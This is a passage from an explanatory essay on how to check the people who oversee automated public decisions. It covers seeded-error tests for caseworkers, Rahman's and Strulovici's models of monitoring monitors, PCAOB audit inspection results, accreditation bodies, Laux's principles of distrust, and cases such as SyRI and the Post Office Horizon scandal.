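A certificate would be more informative if it depended on a practical test. Suppose each caseworker reviews a set of old claims in which the software made 20 known mistakes, and must catch at least 12 to pass. Someone who usually catches 40% of mistakes has about a 6% chance of passing, while someone who catches 80% has a 99% chance. The test also needs a limit on how many correct outputs the caseworker may overturn, or anyone could pass by rejecting everything. Like the trials described earlier, it would need repeating every year or two. People who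 know they are taking a test may also do better than they would on a busy afternoon.

Small authorities can share experts. If each of the 27 EU countries needs a specialist in speech recognition for five weeks a year, three full-time specialists could serve them all. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support the AI Office, and Germany is setting up a centre at the Federal Network Agency to coordinate its authorities and offer them training. Sharing works best for technical testing, because a central team is less likely to know local details such as how Latvian job centres operate. An inspector who needs help urgently may also have to wait while the team helps a larger country.

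Fees on industry could pay for more staff, and Stein and colleagues recommend combining them with public money. In Germany, the financial regulator, which will supervise banks' use of AI, already gets its funding from charges to the firms it supervises, while the Federal Network Agency depends on the federal budget for its AI work. Fees protect a watchdog from spending cuts, but an industry that pays them will expect a say in how the watchdog spends the money. A compulsory charge set by law is safer than one the regulator negotiates with companies.

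The EU charges very large platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, but caps each fee at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. If the EU applied the same cap to AI, it would exempt any developer that was losing money, however risky its models were.

Movement between companies and regulators is harder to judge because it brings in both knowledge and conflicts of interest. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. But Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The difference may be because a lawyer can impress many future employers by winning a difficult case, while an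 examiner can please a particular firm by being lenient.

An AI inspector may be more like the patent examiner, since only a few companies build the most advanced models and an inspector might deal with one of them for years. The AI Office's contracts add to the problem because they limit new recruits to six years. All of them will eventually need another job, and the companies they supervised may offer the best-paid ones.

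A cooling-off period could bar departing staff for a year from joining any company whose case they had handled. The regulator could pay their salary for that year if they found no other work, so that the rule does not put off good applicants. Secondments from companies need stricter rules, because people on secondment already know who their next employer will be. They can teach a regulator's staff how to test models, but they should not work on the files of their own company or its competitors. Permanent recruits from AI companies may own shares worth more than several years of public pay, and should sell them before they inspect any company in the industry.

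## Who checks the overseers, and where does the chain end?

An agency that worries about an inspector's next job can appoint someone to watch the inspector, but that person may want a job in industry too. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem in a satire about husbands who put their wives under guard. He thought this was useless because nobody could trust the guards either, and asked a question usually translated as "Who will guard the guards themselves?" Some five centuries earlier, Plato had dismissed the problem in the *Republic*, where Socrates says that a city's guardians must not get drunk and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

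In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) addressed the problem that if every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends and a society runs out of guards. He observed that people still enforce many rules fairly well, and suggested several reasons. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to discipline those below them. Self-interest can also lead people to enforce rules. Even corrupt supervisors have a reason to control corrupt police if they hold elected office, because voters can remove them.

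Hurwicz also described a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so every guard is watched without adding a fourth. But the circle works only if watching people makes them honest, which Hurwicz assumed. It would also fail if the three guards agreed to split the treasure.

Large American audit firms had a similar arrangement until 2002. They reviewed one another's quality control, and no big firm ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time Andersen's client Enron collapsed. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

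### Paying a monitor to look

Even an honest monitor may be lazy, and nobody else can see whether the monitor is checking. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a way to pay monitors to check. A draft of the article (Rahman, 2010) begins with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch, or for each night without one, he can report whatever earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

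The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had earlier proposed making the monitor the owner, who keeps the profits. Rahman objects that an owner who pays workers according to their effort has a reason to under-report that effort.

In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

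The formal version has an owner, a worker and a monitor. The owner secretly gives the worker one of two instructions, to work (with probability μ) or to shirk (with probability 1 − μ). The monitor earns 1/μ for correctly reporting "worked", 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting "shirked", and nothing for a wrong report. Not having to look is worth 1 to the monitor. With μ = 0.9, a correct report of "worked" earns about 1.11 and a correct report of "shirked" earns 10.

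| What the monitor does | Average payment | Value of not looking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports truthfully | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says "worked" without looking | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Says "shirked" without looking | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Looking and the two guesses are now worth the same, so guessing is no longer better than looking. If the owner raises both payments by 10%, looking is worth 2.2 and either guess is worth only 2.1.

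The difference in payments matters. If every correct report earned the same bonus *B*, a monitor who always said "worked" would collect it 90% of the time. Looking would be worthwhile only if *B* > 1 + 0.9*B*, so the bonus would have to exceed 10, which is five times the average payment in the table.

One drawback is that the payment for catching a fault grows as planted faults become rarer. If the worker shirks one time in a thousand, a correct report of shirking must earn 1,000. Rahman accepts that real employers can't pay unlimited amounts. Planted shirking also reduces the owner's output somewhat. Rahman suggests avoiding this by having the worker do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks.

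The owner might also cheat by lying about the secret instruction in order to avoid paying. Rahman sketches a version with two workers in which all the wages and penalties pass between the workers and the monitor. The owner then neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, so nobody needs to monitor the owner. This would end the chain only if the person at the top has no stake in the reports. The head of a benefits agency, for example, has a stake if they have promised ministers that the fraud software works.

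### Seeded errors in a caseworker's queue

A seeded error is a known mistake placed secretly among real cases to test whether a reviewer is looking. Joan's agency could invent claimants whom the software would wrongly flag, such as two sisters who share a bank account, and mix their files into a caseworker's queue. Rahman's owner always knows the right answer, but the agency knows it only for the files it has planted, so it has to plant some correct flags too.

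Suppose that over several months a caseworker gets 10 planted files with wrong flags and 90 with correct ones. Under Rahman's formula, the agency gives her 10 points for each wrong flag she overturns and 1.11 for each correct flag she upholds. She gets 100 points whether she upholds everything or overturns everything, and 200 for a perfect record. If she catches 40% of the wrong flags and overturns 3% of the correct ones, she gets about 137, which is clearly better than guessing. But a reviewer with those same rates made matters worse in the earlier example, where only 5% of the software's outputs were wrong. The agency can therefore use the score to check that the caseworker is examining the files, but it still has to work out whether her reviews help.

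Ten planted errors are enough to detect rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who usually catches 40% of errors would miss all ten less than 1% of the time. Planted errors are a poor basis for bonuses, though, because the agency would need to give each caseworker nearly 400 of them to reliably distinguish one who catches 40% from one who catches 50%.

The planted files have to be convincing. If Joan's caseworker phones an invented claimant, someone must answer. The agency must also withdraw the file before paying any money. The errors must be as hard to spot as real ones. The internal auditor should write them, because a benefits manager who wants a good catch rate will be tempted to plant easy mistakes.

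Planted errors may also make people more alert. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors raises the share of files that contain one, though a few extra files may not raise it enough to matter.

Rahman lists many precedents. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who handed them in. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) superimposes pictures of bombs on X-ray screens and has testers try to smuggle weapons through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Finding weaknesses this way does not ensure that they get fixed. In 2019, GAO reported that the TSA had logged nine security vulnerabilities from its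 own covert tests since 2015 and had formally resolved none of them by September 2018.

Covert tests stop working when someone tips off the monitor. In April 2006, an office at TSA headquarters emailed airport security officials to warn them about covert tests and described some of the testers. In Rahman's model, the worker and the monitor can both avoid effort if the worker tells the monitor the secret instruction. Rahman shows that different payments can remove the worker's reason to volunteer it, but they can't stop the monitor from buying it.

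Something very similar happened at the accounting firm KPMG. In 2014 the PCAOB found that 46% of the KPMG audits it inspected were deficient, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). Partners in the department that ran KPMG's own quality control responded by recruiting PCAOB employees who could help them obtain confidential information. From 2015 to 2017, they got lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and the criteria it used to choose them, according to an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

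### When neighbours can bribe each other

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before. It assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, that investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, and that a monitor who finds wrongdoing can hide it in return for a bribe. It proves that, under these assumptions, the chain cannot sustain honest investigation if there is any upper limit on rewards.

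A reward large enough to stop an inspector from taking bribes also gives him a reason to make false accusations. Suppose a caseworker who breaks the rules faces a fine of €1,000. An inspector who catches her must earn at least €1,000 for reporting it, because otherwise she could offer him more than his reward to keep quiet and still pay less than the fine. But the inspector can now earn €1,000 by making up an accusation. To deter him, the agency sends a second inspector to check the accusation and fines the first if it was baseless. If the second inspector detects 80% of baseless accusations, that fine must be at least €1,250, since 80% of €1,250 is €1,000.

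The second inspector must then earn at least €1,250 for exposing the first, or the first could bribe him to stay silent. The third must earn at least €1,563, and so on, until the reward exceeds €1 million for the 32nd inspector.

No agency has 32 inspectors in a row, but a failure at the end of a chain can spread back to the start. If the money runs out at the tenth inspector, the tenth has no reason to investigate honestly. The ninth then has no honest check to fear and stops too, and the same happens with each earlier inspector, back to the first. The 25% increase at each link comes from the numbers in the example. Strulovici's proof shows that for any ceiling on rewards, honest checking requires rewards to grow by at least some fixed percentage at each link, so they eventually exceed the ceiling.

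If the inspectors detected 99% of baseless accusations, the reward would grow by only about 1% per link and take about 70 links to double. The theorem would still hold, but few inspectors would base their conduct on what the 70th person in the chain might do. So detailed records of who decided what, and on what evidence, probably make a chain more reliable in practice.

Strulovici also criticises Hurwicz's circle of guards because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches him, which makes it easier for the guards to collude.

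Real institutions break several of the theorem's assumptions. Some inspectors are honest even when it costs them money, as Hurwicz expected of his intervenors. An agency can make bribery difficult, as random assignment and unannounced rechecks did in Gujarat. Using several monitors at each level makes collusion harder, though Strulovici notes that the monitors must then agree on what they found. People outside the chain can examine the original decision without waiting for the next inspector.

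Collusion can happen without a bribe. An auditor who hopes for another contract or an inspector who hopes for a job can be lenient without anyone making an offer, and laws against bribery don't cover this.

### Who certifies the certifiers?

Several industries already have bodies that check the checkers. The chains are quite short.

| | Company accounts in the US | Medical devices in the EU | AI management certificates |
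|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker** | Audit firm | Notified body | Certification company |
| **Who checks the checker** | PCAOB | National authority, with a joint assessment team | Accreditation body |
| **Next link** | SEC, then Congress | European Commission and other member states | Other accreditation bodies |

Accreditation is formal confirmation by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent. For AI, the main certificate so far is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation manages its AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the companies that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know. An accreditation body examines a certifier's files and sends assessors to watch its auditors at work.

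Those auditors know they are being watched, so the visit shows what they can do rather than what they normally do. Also, the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so Joan's agency could earn one for good procedures even if its fraud score is usually wrong about siblings.

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, in a version of Hurwicz's circle. EU law reduces the temptation to be lenient by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete for customers. In the United States, accreditation bodies compete, so a certifier that dislikes one can try another.

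Accredited certifiers can still fail badly. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian company accredited to do this work, certified that a clothing factory in Karachi met a standard on working conditions, including safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but an inspection should still have found the barred windows.

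### Joint assessments after the breast implant scandal

The scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse's breast implants exposed a weakness in how national authorities approve notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. A notified body approved in one EU country can certify products for all of them, so an authority that approves a weak one helps a local business while much of the harm falls on people abroad.

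In 2012 journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and The Daily Telegraph in effect ran a seeded-error test. They invented a hip implant with design faults like those of a model its manufacturer had recalled. They approached notified bodies about approving it, and a Czech one was willing to do so.

Since 2013, national authorities have had to let outsiders take part when they approve a notified body for medical devices. Under the current rules, the outside team normally consists of a Commission expert and two experts from other member states. This is better than authorities simply checking one another, because people in the visiting experts' own countries will use the products. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years, though some may have left for commercial reasons.

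Stricter checks also created a backlog. The EU's new medical device law required every notified body to apply again and pass a joint assessment. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted more than 8,000 applications for certificates under the law, and the notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. The EU postponed its deadlines to keep existing devices on the market.

The AI Act doesn't require joint assessments for its own notified bodies. The Commission must investigate if there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and can suspend or withdraw the body's status if the national government fails to act. But unlike a joint assessment, an investigation will usually start only after a complaint or a visible failure.

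### Inspecting the audit firms

The PCAOB regularly publishes a failure rate for auditors, which no AI regulator does. Its inspectors examine some of each firm's audits and record a "Part I.A deficiency" when they believe the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, which is close to rubber-stamping.

The rates have fallen quickly. The PCAOB reported 46% for all inspected firms in 2023. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest figures, which come from parts of 780 audits.

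| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (Big Four) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the networks, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The results vary even among the six largest US firms. Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reports rates of 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young and 13% for KPMG, but 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

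These rates don't describe all audits, because inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risky areas. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center represents the audit industry, but the caveat is fair, because an auditor can fail to check a figure that happens to be right, just as a caseworker can approve a correct flag without reading it.

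A falling rate could mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects leniency. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends would have brought the Big Four's rate down to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. He puts the odds that chance explains their latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

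Kramer is suspicious of the next link in the chain. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and has replaced all but one of its board members. It also approved a 9.4% cut in the board's 2026 budget, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). Firms can ask the board to change a draft report before publication and then ask the SEC to review the final one, both in confidence. Kramer notes that the Big Four's reports had the same date in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026, which could mean that the board was considering objections. The PCAOB's chairman used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative.

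The wider figures, published after Kramer wrote, don't fit favouritism towards the Big Four very well, since rates at small American firms also fell sharply. General leniency could explain that fall, but it less easily explains the slight rise among foreign members of the global networks. Evidence from other regulators is mixed. CPAB (2026), Canada's national audit regulator, found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. An international survey found that problems became slightly more common in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. So there was no worldwide leap in audit quality to explain the American result.

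To help settle the matter, the PCAOB could have a separate team re-inspect a random sample of audits from 2023 and 2025 without seeing the original findings. If the team also found far fewer deficiencies in the later audits, the auditors probably did improve. New York's Comptroller checked the city's work on bias audits in much the same way.

Kramer suggests that Congress could demand the draft reports and companies' audit committees could ask their own auditors for them. People can raise these questions only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish its inspection results. No regulator publishes how often AI auditors sign off without enough evidence, so nobody could have the same argument about them.

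### Laux's six principles of distrust

Laux's answer to the regress is to design every oversight job on the assumption that the person in it may be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can trust a government partly because they can vote it out and take it to court. Laux reduces Sztompka's list of democratic safeguards to six principles, aimed mainly at public bodies.

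| Principle | What it could mean at Joan's agency | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish evidence that caseworkers catch wrong flags | Precise numbers can hide disputes about what is fair |
| Periodical mandates | Replace the outside auditor after a fixed term | The new auditor has to learn the system |
| Collective decisions | Have three people decide the hardest cases | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
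| Limited powers | Let a second body challenge the auditor | The second body may know less |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let Joan appeal, and sue if oversight fails | She needs to know what went wrong |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how well it does | Most people can't use technical reports |

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority decision is right 89.6% of the time. Two reviewers have no majority when they disagree, so Laux would add a third to the EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches if the rule is meant to improve judgment. But if all three reviewers see the score of 87 before they open Joan's file, they may make the same mistake, and their majority decision may be no more accurate than one reviewer's.

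Limiting each overseer's powers is meant to ensure that others can challenge it. Laux suggests that several bodies with similar technical skill could check each other, perhaps in a competitive market. Competition is risky if the organisation under review chooses its own reviewer, as Gujarat's factories did. A second body also needs its own access to the facts, which Australia's Ombudsman lacked during Robodebt.

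Testing caseworkers with planted errors conflicts with transparency, because a caseworker who knows which files are fake will pass every test. The agency can avoid most of this conflict by announcing that it plants errors and publishing the catch rates afterwards, while keeping secret which files are fake.

Laux judges that the principles address bad incentives better than incompetence. Fixed terms and limited powers make an auditor harder to capture, but they don't improve the auditor's knowledge of statistics. Laux also accepts that somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, which is easier when the goal is preventing injuries than when it is fairness.

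Overseers increasingly use AI in their work, and Laux argues that they should disclose it. An AI reviewer can read every file without getting tired and has no career to protect. But it may share blind spots with the software it checks, especially if both come from the same developer, and whoever configures it can make it lenient. It needs to be tested with seeded errors and have its decisions rechecked as much as a human reviewer does.

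### Courts, reporters and the people affected

Courts can bypass the chain of overseers and review a decision or the rules behind it. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud. Civil society groups brought the case, so the court could consider the whole scheme, not just one person's benefits. The government had refused to disclose the risk model. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

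A lawsuit can also uncover errors that nobody inside an agency has noticed. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. A lawsuit by a legal aid organisation revealed that the software had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours because it mishandled cerebral palsy. The people affected had a strong reason to look for mistakes, and a court could make officials answer questions from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

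But judges can also trust computers too much. From 1999 to 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to the system's records. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven branch operators in 2009. The High Court didn't find until 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In January 2024, days after a television drama about the scandal, the government promised a law to quash the convictions, and Parliament passed it that May.

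The magazine had no power over the Post Office, but was independent of it. It also helped the branch operators find each other, after the Post Office had told many of them that nobody else was having problems. The long delay shows the weakness of relying on the press. Reporters can publish a true story for years before anyone with power responds, and a system that makes small mistakes about many people may never produce a story that gets attention.

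Affected people could instead take part before a system goes live. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the US government recruit and train people who are subject to AI decisions. They would help agencies choose software and help write technical standards. The proposal is modelled on a Food and Drug Administration programme that involves patients in decisions such as how to design a drug trial and which results to measure. That programme grew out of pressure from AIDS patients.

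Someone who has lived on benefits could have told Joan's agency that siblings often share a bank account, which the developers might have learned only after months of wrong flags. Representatives also have a direct interest in finding errors, so they depend less on the goodwill of whoever is above them in the chain. But they would have stronger reasons to look for wrongful refusals than for undetected fraud, so the agency would still need someone to look for fraud.

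The Federation of American Scientists warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no influence over the decision. An agency that picks the representatives can pick agreeable ones, so claimants' organisations could choose them instead. The representatives should be able to see the test results, require written answers to their questions and publish their objections before the launch. The agency could still overrule them, but it would have to do so in public, and a court or reporter could use the objections later.
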